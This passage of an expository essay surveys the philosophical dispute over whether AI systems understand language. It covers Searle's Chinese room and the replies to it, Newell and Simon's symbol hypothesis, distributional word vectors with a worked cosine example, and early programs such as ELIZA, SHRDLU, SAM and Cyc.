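# Can machines understand symbols? The dispute over meaning and grounding in AI, and why some researchers avoid the word "understand"

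## What the dispute is about

Computer programs have answered questions in ordinary language since the 1960s. For most of that time, philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have disagreed about whether any such program understands the language it handles. A program works on marks such as letters, words, codes and lists of numbers, which people take to be about restaurants, wages or planets. The dispute is over whether the marks are about anything for the program itself, and what evidence could settle that.

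A much-used example comes from programs that Roger Schank's group built at Yale in the 1970s. A man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people say no, although the story never mentions eating. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they used a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants to fill in what the story left out. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used the example to attack the claim that such a program literally understands the story. In his view, it understands nothing at all.

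Suppose a program correctly answers questions about a thousand stories. Anyone who still asks whether it understands them must be looking for something besides right answers, and people look for different things.

### Three questions in one word

The word "understand" combines questions of aboutness, competence and experience. The aboutness question is whether the program's word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers for the program itself or only for the people who read its output. The competence question is whether the program can use its words properly, including in cases its makers did not prepare it for. The experience question is whether there is anything it is like for the program to follow the story, as there is for a reader. For people, the three questions usually have the same answer, so everyday speech has had little reason to separate them.

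Competence looks like the easiest of these to check, but a higher test score may not show better understanding. In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed distances and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t² (g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time), which ignores air friction, and gets 76% right. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if understanding is just performance on the test, but EQUATION does if understanding depends on what a system has inside it, since EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. A test with times missing from the table would also favour EQUATION, so someone who cares only about performance could still conclude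 that EQUATION understands better by choosing harder questions. Much of the experimental work on language models involves this choice between testing what a system does and examining what it contains.

What a system's words are about may depend as much on its history as on its abilities. Chen and colleagues describe a family of theories in which a speaker's word "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because the speaker belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to him. On these theories, two internally identical systems could differ in what their words are about because they acquired those words differently. To illustrate the role of experience, the same review borrows a remark from the philosopher Stephen Turner about a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not yet experienced love, even if she knows the word.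 Researchers have no accepted way to measure experience, so it is hard to use as a test for machines or anything else.

Whether a machine understands and whether it is conscious can have different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone might hold that running a program can create understanding without creating consciousness, or that a sophisticated robot could have the consciousness of a dog and still understand no human language. Searle linked understanding closely to consciousness, and by 2010 he was stating his conclusion in terms of consciousness as well as meaning. According to the encyclopedia, his 1980 argument does not directly support that shift.

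Much of the dispute comes from people answering different questions. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says a system understands a property of a thing when it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably linked to the thing, and supports reliable prediction. He argues that current systems often meet this standard, though their understanding is fractured and falls short of the scientific ideal. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He said he understood English better than French, French better than German, and Chinese not at all, and he put the computer's understanding at zero. These views need not contradict each other, since Freeborn mostly asks what a system can do and Searle whether its internal states are about anything. But Searle's question also applies to Freeborn's stable link, because it may belong to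 the system or only to the people who use it.

A claim about understanding also has to specify what is doing the understanding and what is being understood. Chen and colleagues ask "Does S understand T?" and point out that S might be a whole class of networks, one trained model, a model with access to the internet, or a model together with the person who prompts it. T might be English syntax, the meanings of words, or a patient. Answering the question for one pair of S and T gives little evidence about other pairs.

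Asking the systems themselves does not help settle the dispute. Someone asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood English words, and it said that it did. After the same person raised Searle's argument, it said that it does not truly understand meaning in the human sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports both answers and calls them inconsistent.

### Symbols, syntax and semantics

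A clerk types E017, 40 and 22.50 into a payroll program, and it prints 900.00. Each of these is a *symbol*, a mark that a system handles by its shape or identity and that stands for something by convention. The *syntax* is the form of the symbols and the rules for combining them, regardless of what they mean. Here the rule is to multiply the second entry by the third and print the product. The *semantics* is what the symbols mean. The 40 means hours worked last week, the 22.50 means pay per hour, and the line is true only if the employee worked 40 hours. *Reference* is the relation between an expression and the thing it is about, so E017 refers to a particular woman in the accounts department. *Intentionality*, a technical term with no special connection to intending, is the property of being about something. The clerk's belief that this woman is owed 900 is about her. A thought can have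 this property even when its object does not exist, as thoughts about Harry Potter do.

The program would run in exactly the same way if the numbers were about paint, since forty litres at 22.50 a litre also cost 900. The numbers stand for wages only because the people in the payroll office use the printout that way. Searle held that every computer program is like this, whatever its size. In his view, a program has syntax but no semantics, and any intentionality it seems to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality, as opposed to the *original* intentionality of a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction. He held that all intentionality is derived, because saying that a person or a machine has a belief is a way of predicting its behaviour. Hardly anyone thinks the payroll program understands wages. The dispute is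 over whether some far larger program would differ from it in kind.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The early AI researchers had a reason to expect that symbols would be enough, at least for intelligent behaviour. Its best-known statement is the Turing Award lecture that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University gave in October 1975 and published in March 1976. A physical symbol system, as Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, define it, is a machine that contains symbols, joins them into larger structures called expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. Two notions connect the expressions to other things:

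- *Designation*: an expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect that object, or lets its behaviour depend on the object.
- *Interpretation*: the system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out.

They also require that a symbol be able to designate any expression, so its shape is arbitrary. Expressions must stay as they are until something explicitly changes them, and the system must be able to hold an essentially unlimited number of them. General-purpose computers come close to meeting the definition.

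Newell and Simon hypothesise that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. They use "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour of the same scope as human behaviour, suited to the system's ends and surroundings. They present the hypothesis as an empirical claim, comparable to the cell doctrine in biology, and say that it could be false.

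Newell and Simon's notion of designation is weaker than what Searle wanted from meaning. In the payroll program, E017 designates a stored record because the program can fetch the record and change it. If the program also orders bank transfers, the same code lets it have some effect on the world outside. Designation requires this kind of access, but it does not require the machine to know what a wage is. Read strictly, the 1976 hypothesis therefore concerns competence. Searle attacked the stronger claim, which he also found in their writings, that the cognition of a suitably programmed computer is the same as a human being's.

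### Words as lists of numbers

Present-day language models represent words and passages as *embeddings*, rather than as the arbitrary marks Newell and Simon described. An embedding is a list of numbers, also called a vector, which a network learns so that words or passages people use in similar ways get similar lists. The lists for "cherry" and "strawberry" resemble each other, so the likeness is in the representations themselves. With arbitrary symbols, a programmer who wants the machine to treat both as fruit must add a rule.

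The idea that a word's meaning is related to the contexts in which it occurs predates today's AI. The American linguist Zellig Harris defined a word's distribution as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), he observed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". In his example, people will accept "eye-doctor" in place of "oculist" almost anywhere, except in sentences such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". "Lawyer" shares some of the environments of "oculist" but not others, such as sentences about having one's eyes examined. The Association for Computational Linguistics' reference page *Distributional Hypothesis* lists Harris's paper alongside a 1957 survey by the British linguist J. R. Firth, who held that one knows a word by the company it keeps.

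The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count. The counts in the table below come from Arundel Notes' *Vector Semantics (Jurafsky Martin)*, a set of study notes on a standard textbook. Each cell shows how many times the word on the left occurs near the word at the top, for instance within four words of it.

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
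| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector. To compare two rows, multiply them column by column and add up the products, which gives the *dot product*. For cherry and strawberry this is 2×0 + 8×0 + 9×1 + 442×60 + 25×19 = 27,004. For cherry and digital it is 2×1670 + 8×1683 + 9×85 + 442×5 + 25×4 = 19,879. The two results are surprisingly close. "Digital" is a far more frequent word than "strawberry" in these texts, and big counts produce big products. The dot product, as Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, warns his students, is biased by the length of the vectors. The remedy is to divide by both lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is the *cosine* of the angle between the vectors:

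cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The lengths are about 442.9 for cherry, 62.9 for strawberry and 2,372.5 for digital.

- cherry and strawberry: 27,004 / (442.9 × 62.9) ≈ 0.97
- cherry and digital: 19,879 / (442.9 × 2,372.5) ≈ 0.02

For counts like these, a cosine of 1 means that two words appear alongside the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means that they appear alongside none of the same words. The calculation separated fruit from computing without any information about fruit. If someone replaced each distinct English word in the texts with its own code number throughout, both cosines would stay the same.

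Well before language models, researchers disputed whether such similarities amount to meaning. Harris claimed only a correlation. He thought a linguist could use the company words keep to measure roughly how far two words differ in meaning, but warned that this could not fully define a word's meaning. Sahlgren (2008) went further and argued that, on the assumptions of the distributional approach, distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning. His conclusion depends on those assumptions, which a critic who thinks meaning includes reference to things outside language will reject.

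A language model gets its embeddings by prediction instead of by counting. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291, which are as arbitrary as any classical symbol. The network then replaces each number with its embedding and adjusts the embeddings according to the other words, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. From the result it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training repeatedly changes the network's numbers, including the embeddings, over enormous quantities of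 text to make the token that actually came next more probable. Engineers then train the model further on examples of instructions and responses, on human ratings of its output, and often on solving problems by writing out intermediate steps. Text is no longer the only input. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also uses "language model" for networks that process images, computer code and commands to other software, and it covers systems that act on what they produce. Arguments about systems that learn from text alone therefore do not automatically apply to the systems people now use.

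### Chronology

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing proposes judging a machine by whether it can pass for a person in written conversation |
| 1954 | Harris publishes *Distributional Structure* |
| 1957 | Firth publishes his synopsis of linguistic theory |
| 1965–66 | Joseph Weizenbaum presents ELIZA, a conversation program; the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticises AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* |
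| 1972–73 | Terry Winograd publishes his work on SHRDLU, a program that discusses and moves toy blocks |
| 1976 | Newell and Simon publish the physical symbol system hypothesis |
| 1977 | Schank and Robert Abelson publish their work on scripts, the stored descriptions behind the restaurant stories |
| 1980 | Searle publishes the Chinese room argument |
| 1990 | Stevan Harnad sets out the symbol grounding problem; Searle and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argue in *Scientific American* |
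| 2011 | IBM's Watson beats human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 2017 | Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduce the transformer, the network design behind today's language models |
| 2019 | Google's BERT model comes close to the maximum score on standard tests of language understanding |
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 performs many tasks without separate training for each |
| 2021 | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues publish *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* |
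| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer survey the debate over understanding in language models |
| 2025 | Language models reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad; researchers trace two-step reasoning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku; Searle dies |
| 2026 | Chen and colleagues publish their framework for claims about machine understanding |

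## Early programs said to understand language

In the 1960s and 1970s, AI researchers responded to doubts about machines and language by writing programs that held conversations, obeyed typed commands and answered questions about stories. They disagreed about whether these programs understood anything, and some later retracted their original claims.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the early 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent the chatbot. ELIZA follows a script, a list of keywords with templates and stock replies for each. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions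 a boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose.

One line in Weizenbaum's sample conversation is "He says I'm depressed much of the time." With the script he published, ELIZA handles it as follows:

1. It scans the sentence for keywords, finds "I'm", and replaces it with "YOU'RE".
2. The rule for that keyword drops everything before it and leaves "YOU ARE depressed much of the time".
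3. ELIZA compares this with a series of templates. The first requires "want" or "need" straight after "YOU", so it fails. The second requires "YOU ARE", then any words or none, then "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", then anything at all. It fits.
4. That template's first reply is "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE" followed by whichever of the four words turned up, so ELIZA prints "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED".

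The template allows any words between "are" and "depressed", so a user who typed "I'm not depressed" would have got the same condolences. A team found the original program's code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running again on an emulator, as *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes.

The conversation ends when the user types only "Bullies", which contains no keyword. Earlier she had typed that her boyfriend made her come there. When "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a line, ELIZA saves an altered copy of the phrase to use when a later line has no keyword. It now prints "DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT", followed by the saved words about the boyfriend. This is the only reply in the conversation that draws on anything before the line it answers, as Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, so readers supply any other continuity they notice.

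Weizenbaum did not at first claim that ELIZA understood. In *ELIZA* (1966), he wrote that a program stops seeming magical once someone explains how it works, and that few programs needed explaining more. He proposed testing whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, a stricter test than whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA is almost bound to fail this test because it discards nearly everything the user types. Weizenbaum added that one of the program's main aims so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a useful successor would have to reveal its own. He did allow that a script contains a little knowledge of the world. For example, ELIZA responds to "Everybody hates me" by asking whether the user is thinking of anyone in particular, a reply based on the fact that people who say "everybody" often mean someone specific.

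By 1967 Weizenbaum was more willing to credit programs with understanding. He argued that no person ever understands another completely, since that would take sharing the other's whole life, and that no test of understanding is absolutely reliable. People understand one another well enough for some purpose, he reasoned, so a machine's understanding must also be judged relative to a purpose. His example was a new version of ELIZA that could store facts and calculate. The user typed in some formulas for areas, gave a ball a radius of 10 and asked for its area. The program asked whether a ball was a circle and, when told no, whether it was a sphere. When told yes, it printed 1256.6359. Weizenbaum concluded that programs like this "understood what they were being told". The keyword mechanism had hardly changed since 1966, but the program now kept what it learned, used it, and asked for missing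 information.

The same paper contains the best-known story about ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of how well the program maintained an illusion, though it is better evidence about people than about programs.

### SHRDLU and procedural semantics

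Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. Its user typed to it about a small world of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. The blocks and the hand that moved them existed only as drawings on a display screen and records in the computer's memory. According to the course notes *Winograd's SHRDLU*, he wanted to try out complicated models of language and thought he should do it by building a program that really understood English, if only about one small subject. Winograd wrote in his report on the system, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, that SHRDLU combined a complete grammatical analysis of each sentence with knowledge about the rest of the conversation and about the world.

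Winograd's published dialogue begins with an instruction to pick up a big red block. SHRDLU turns this instruction into an action in three stages.

*Sentence.* The grammar identifies a command with the verb "pick up" and the object "a big red block".

Each part of the command "pick up a big red block" contributes a piece of program. "Block" contributes a test for being a block, "red" a test of colour and "big" a test of size. Because the phrase uses "a" and not "the", any object that passes all three tests will do. "Pick up" contributes a procedure for lifting things. The combined program finds an X that is a block, red and big, then lifts X.

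SHRDLU runs this program. It searches its records and finds a suitable red block, but the grasping procedure requires a clear top, and a green block is sitting there. SHRDLU sets a new goal of clearing the top. It finds a free space, moves the green block there, lifts the red block and prints "OK".

The next command in the dialogue is to grasp the pyramid, but there are several, so SHRDLU prints that it does not know which one the user means. Weizenbaum had asked for a program that exposes its misunderstandings, as SHRDLU does here. SHRDLU could also work out what many pronouns referred to by checking which reading made sense among the blocks. AI researchers later used pronoun puzzles named after Winograd as a test.

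This design suggested a theory of meaning called *procedural semantics*, which holds that a word's meaning is a procedure and a sentence's meaning is the program formed by combining its words' procedures. The meaning of "red", for example, is whatever someone does to decide whether to apply the word. The theory appealed to AI researchers because it replaced a mysterious relation with something they could write and run. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert took a related view of intelligence in general, as the ability to use large amounts of varied knowledge "in procedural ways" rather than the possession of a few uniform principles.

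The American philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the theory in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978). *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett 1991) describes the paper as aimed at AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor first argued that turning an English sentence into a program is translation. A Dutch–Latin dictionary pairs words correctly without telling anyone what either language is about, and the same is true of a translation from English into machine code. Taken by itself, machine code is only about which numbers go to which places in the machine's memory. Fodor imagined one program that simulates the Six-Day War and another that plays chess, and pointed out that both could be translated into the same machine code.

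Defenders can reply that a procedure need not end in memory. If SHRDLU had a camera and a real arm, its procedure for "red" would respond to red things and not only to records that contain the word RED. Fodor objected that this version still equates a word's meaning with the way people check whether it applies, a doctrine that most philosophers had given up. One person may identify gold by rubbing it on a touchstone and another by testing it with acid, yet both mean gold. In Fodor's own theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* summarises it, a concept gets its content from its relation to things in the environment. Both sides could therefore accept that a camera might help, but they disagreed about whether the checking procedure is part of the meaning or only a means of connecting a word to its object. Defenders could not make this reply for SHRDLU as Winograd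 built it, since its blocks were themselves symbols.

A user could tell SHRDLU that she owned the blue pyramid. It would print "I UNDERSTAND" and could later answer questions about what she owned. But it had no information about buying, lending or stealing, so owning was only a label that its rules attached to objects. The dialogue also ran smoothly partly because Winograd had worked through it line by line, as he recalled in a 1991 interview. He said that a question from outside it had only some chance of getting an answer. He had never tried to make a program that strangers could use.

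### Scripts and SAM

A world of toy blocks leaves out most of what people know. Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson wanted programs that could read about ordinary life, so they supplied the missing knowledge as *scripts*, the stored descriptions of everyday situations that the burnt-hamburger example relies on. The Yale group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) had scripts for riding a bus, riding the subway and eating in a restaurant. The restaurant script alone took up about 64,000 characters and covered entering, ordering, eating, paying and leaving, with causal links between the steps.

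In one of SAM's stories, a hostess seats a man named John and gives him a menu, he orders lobster, the service is quick, and he leaves a large tip and goes. SAM first turns each sentence into a formula built from a few basic acts, such as PTRANS for physical movement and INGEST for eating. "John walked into Leone's" and "John came into Leone's from the subway" both fit the script's pattern for entering a restaurant, so SAM can ignore the difference. It then matches each formula to its place in the script and fills the gaps between them, adding that John read the menu, ate and paid, which the story never mentions.

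SAM answered questions from that representation. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* explains how it chose answers that were natural as well as correct. Asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM printed that the hostess did. The script specifies that a customer gets a menu but not who brings it, so SAM took the question to be about who brought it. For "why" questions, it looked up the next goal in the script, answering that John went to the restaurant so that he could eat and paid so that he could leave. Asked whether John enjoyed the lobster, it printed "Probably".

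Lehnert acknowledged the limits of this approach. In one of her examples, a waiter drops a hamburger on the floor and the customer eats it anyway. A reader guesses that the customer did not see it fall. To do the same, a program has to detect that the event is odd and that eating the hamburger conflicts with it, then generate an explanation that resolves the conflict. It also needs information that smoke coming from a wall is strange in a steakhouse but smoke from the barbecue pit is not. Lehnert called such problems "far from resolved". Even answering "Why did John order a hamburger?" required knowledge from outside the script. Wilks (1977), a British researcher on language and AI, reported the more basic doubt that nobody had made clear what hypothesis the use of scripts and similar structures appealed to, or whether other methods could provide the same benefit.

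Schank said that SAM understood. By his 1978 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, SAM understands if it can create "a linked causal chain of conceptualizations that represent what took place". SAM met this standard for restaurant stories, and anyone could check that it did. The definition does not cover whether SAM's symbol for a lobster is about lobsters, an omission Searle would attack.

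In later life Schank used the word in its everyday sense and withheld it from computers. He told IEET's *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI* that in the 1980s he would have predicted a truly intelligent machine within his lifetime. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) listed several things a useful household robot would have to do, including understand when someone tells it something, and called them all "way beyond anything we can do". In the same essay he wrote that a program of his own, which finds a relevant story for a user at the right moment, does not know what it is saying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly applies this remark to IBM's *Jeopardy!* program, Watson. Schank was writing before today's language models, which can respond sensibly to his sample sentence "Robot, the kids hated that song you sang them." His view has aged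 badly as a prediction about competence, but whether such a program knows what it is saying is as contested as ever.

### Know-how and rules

Hubert Dreyfus thought that writing more scripts would never be enough. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human understanding rests on skills and background familiarity that people cannot put into words, and so cannot write down as rules. Part of his argument is that relying only on rules leads to a regress. Every rule needs some judgement about when it applies, and if that judgement takes another rule, the second rule needs judgement too, and so on. People avoid the regress because at some point they stop following rules and just know how to go on, as a driver does.

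Dreyfus applied this to the restaurant script. If someone asks whether the waitress walked to the table forwards or backwards, or whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear, anyone who has eaten out can answer at once, though nobody ever told them. A program with a restaurant script cannot, unless its programmer thought of the question. The programmer can always add the missing fact, but Dreyfus held that the list of such facts is endless and that people never learned them as a list.

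The objection is strong against programs whose knowledge a person has typed in, but much weaker against neural networks, which learn regularities from examples without anyone writing the rules. In the 1980s Dreyfus considered neural networks more promising than symbolic AI, though he doubted that they would succeed either.

Winograd later accepted much of this. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with the Chilean engineer Fernando Flores, he rejected the approach behind SHRDLU. In one of the book's examples, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes. The person can't see any, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true by any dictionary definition of "water", but useless to someone who is thirsty. Winograd and Flores concluded that no fixed definition of "water", and so no stored procedure, can supply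 its meaning, because what counts as water depends on why someone is asking.

They also argued that using language means taking on commitments, and that a computer cannot be answerable for a statement like "I'll be there at six" as a person can. They held a program's makers responsible for what it prints, and said designers should build computers as tools for communication between people.

Language models usually interpret the refrigerator question as a thirsty person would want, so the eggplant example shows a limit of hand-written definitions, not of programs in general. The argument about commitment is unaffected, because it does not depend on how well a program answers.

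### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, drew the opposite lesson from the same failures. He agreed that the programs of the day were brittle, and liked to point out that a medical program given a description of a rusty car might diagnose measles. He blamed their lack of common sense, and in 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, he started Cyc to supply it. Its staff entered everyday facts and rules by hand in a logical notation. These were things encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows them, such as that people who have died stay dead. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. He expected that it would eventually know enough to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself.

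If Cyc had learned to teach itself by reading, it would have been a serious blow to Dreyfus. By 2017 it held about 24.5 million rules and assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. It had found commercial uses, including one that helped medical researchers query patient records, but it had not learned to teach itself by reading. Dreyfus's supporters could say he had predicted this, and Lenat could say the job was bigger than he had thought. Because nobody had decided in advance how many rules would count as a fair trial, the project could not settle the question. Meanwhile, language models learned to answer a wide range of common-sense questions from text alone. This suggests that entering rules by hand is unnecessary for competence, but it doesn't show whether that approach could have worked.

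### What a working program can show about meaning

A working program proves that its methods are enough to produce its behaviour. ELIZA could sustain a conversation with a few dozen keywords, so the ability to converse is poor evidence of understanding. SHRDLU proved that tests and procedures are enough to follow fairly complicated English in a closed world. Neither program shows that people use language the same way. A program's failure proves less than its success, because the fault may lie in that program rather than in its general approach. A procedure's name proves nothing, since a programmer can call a procedure UNDERSTAND whatever it does. The computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked this habit in 1976.

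Weizenbaum expected readers to stop being impressed by ELIZA once they saw how it worked, and most did. But knowing how a program works is not by itself a reason to deny that it understands. A complete account of the brain would presumably also describe many small steps, none of which understands anything, and nobody would conclude that people do not understand. A critic has to say what a particular mechanism lacks, which is easy for ELIZA because it keeps almost nothing of what the user says and draws no conclusions from it.

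SAM is harder to dismiss because it passes Weizenbaum's 1966 test when the story is set in a restaurant. It infers from the order, the service and the tip that John ate the lobster. But it would make the same inferences if an arbitrary code replaced the symbol for "lobster" throughout the program. SAM could also print its long paraphrase of the story in Chinese, using the same representation that produced the English.

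## Searle's Chinese room and the replies to it

John Searle based his objection to AI on the possibility that a program could retell a story in Chinese while knowing nothing about Chinese or the things the story describes. He used Schank's programs as his example because he knew them better than similar programs, but he thought the same reasoning applied to SHRDLU, ELIZA and every other computer simulation of a mental ability.

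Searle argued against a view he called *strong AI*, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands, and that its program explains how people understand. He had no objection to *weak AI*, the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind because they let researchers test theories more rigorously.

### The man in the room

To test a theory of mind, Searle asked what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says. So he imagined carrying out Schank's program by hand. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read and could not reliably tell from Japanese. Someone passes in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch follows, with more English rules about which characters to hand back. All the rules identify characters only by their shape.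 Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "the script", the second "the story" and the third "the questions". They call the characters he hands back "the answers" and the English rules "the program".

The same people also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about them as any native speaker would. Searle then supposes that he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that people outside the room can't tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He understands the English answers but not the Chinese ones.

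Searle could have used any language he could not read in place of Chinese. Van Duijn and colleagues find the choice tendentious because Searle presents a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as unintelligible.

Searle concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing of its stories, because it has nothing that he lacks in the Chinese room. He also concluded that its program does not explain how people understand, because in the room the whole program is running and nobody understands. He allowed that running a program might be one part of human understanding, but said nobody had given any reason to believe it.

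The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several earlier scenes similar to Searle's. Gottfried Leibniz pictured a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, in which a visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the pattern in which the neurons of a single brain fire, and asked whether the nation could then be in pain. Block was criticizing *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, whatever the system is made of. In Searle's version one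 person does all the work, so it seems that this person could simply report whether anyone understands.

### Two arguments

People use the name "Chinese room argument" for two arguments, and a reply can defeat one without touching the other. The encyclopedia sets out the narrow one roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
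2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

This is a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something false. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject a premise. The word "thereby" matters because a native Chinese speaker who took Searle's place in the room would understand the questions while running the program, but not because she was running it.

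Searle published the broad argument in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

In this argument, the room serves only to support the third premise. If the broad argument is sound, it also counts against theories that human thinking is itself computation.

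Neither argument concludes that machines cannot think. Searle regarded brains as machines, so he thought some machines plainly do think. In the magazine article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), published ten years after the original paper, Searle added the premise that brains cause minds. From this he inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, much as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast. He considered it an open question whether silicon could have such powers.

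### The system and the virtual mind

Schank attributed understanding to the computer in the title of his 1978 paper but to the program in its text. Searle's critics took up this ambiguity. According to the *systems reply*, the man is like the processor in a computer, only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese. This reply attacks the second premise of the narrow argument, since one part's failure to understand is poor evidence that the whole does not understand.

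Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and the characters, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still does not know which character stands for a hamburger. Some defenders said that he would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He said the only reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding was that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He added that by this standard his stomach might understand too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

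The comparison with the stomach is weak, because nobody can ask a stomach about a story and get an answer. Searle's reply that the man could memorise the rulebook is better, but it assumes that a person must understand whatever any part of him understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland disputed this, pointing out that modules in people's brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one could not solve those equations. A part of the man might therefore understand Chinese even if he does not. Copeland's point blocks Searle's inference but gives no reason to think that the system understands.

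Defenders of the *virtual mind reply* reject the first premise. They say strong AI need only claim that running the program creates understanding, not that whatever runs the program comes to understand. The understanding might belong to a mind distinct from both the man and the physical system. A games console is a partial parallel, since it can run two characters with incompatible abilities, neither of which is the console.

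The philosopher David Cole developed this reply by asking what the Chinese conversation would be about. People outside might ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", and the answers would not be Searle's. In Searle's own 1990 version, the outsiders ask about a favourite colour, and the man hands back characters that mean he likes blue best but is also fond of green. His real taste in colours has no influence on the answer. Cole then imagined a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in the two languages express different memories and beliefs, and each set includes a denial of knowing the other language. No single mind could fit both sets of answers, so if the program creates any minds, it creates two, and neither is the man's.

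This reply succeeds against the narrow argument. Searle's evidence that nobody understands Chinese is that he does not, which cannot settle the matter if the one who understands would be somebody else. But Cole's conclusion is conditional, and the differing answers do not show that any minds are there, since a novelist can write two characters with incompatible beliefs without creating two minds. The physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the man's work without affecting his own consciousness. The reply also does not answer the broad argument, because it does not explain how the program would give the new mind's words their meaning.

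### Robots and simulated brains

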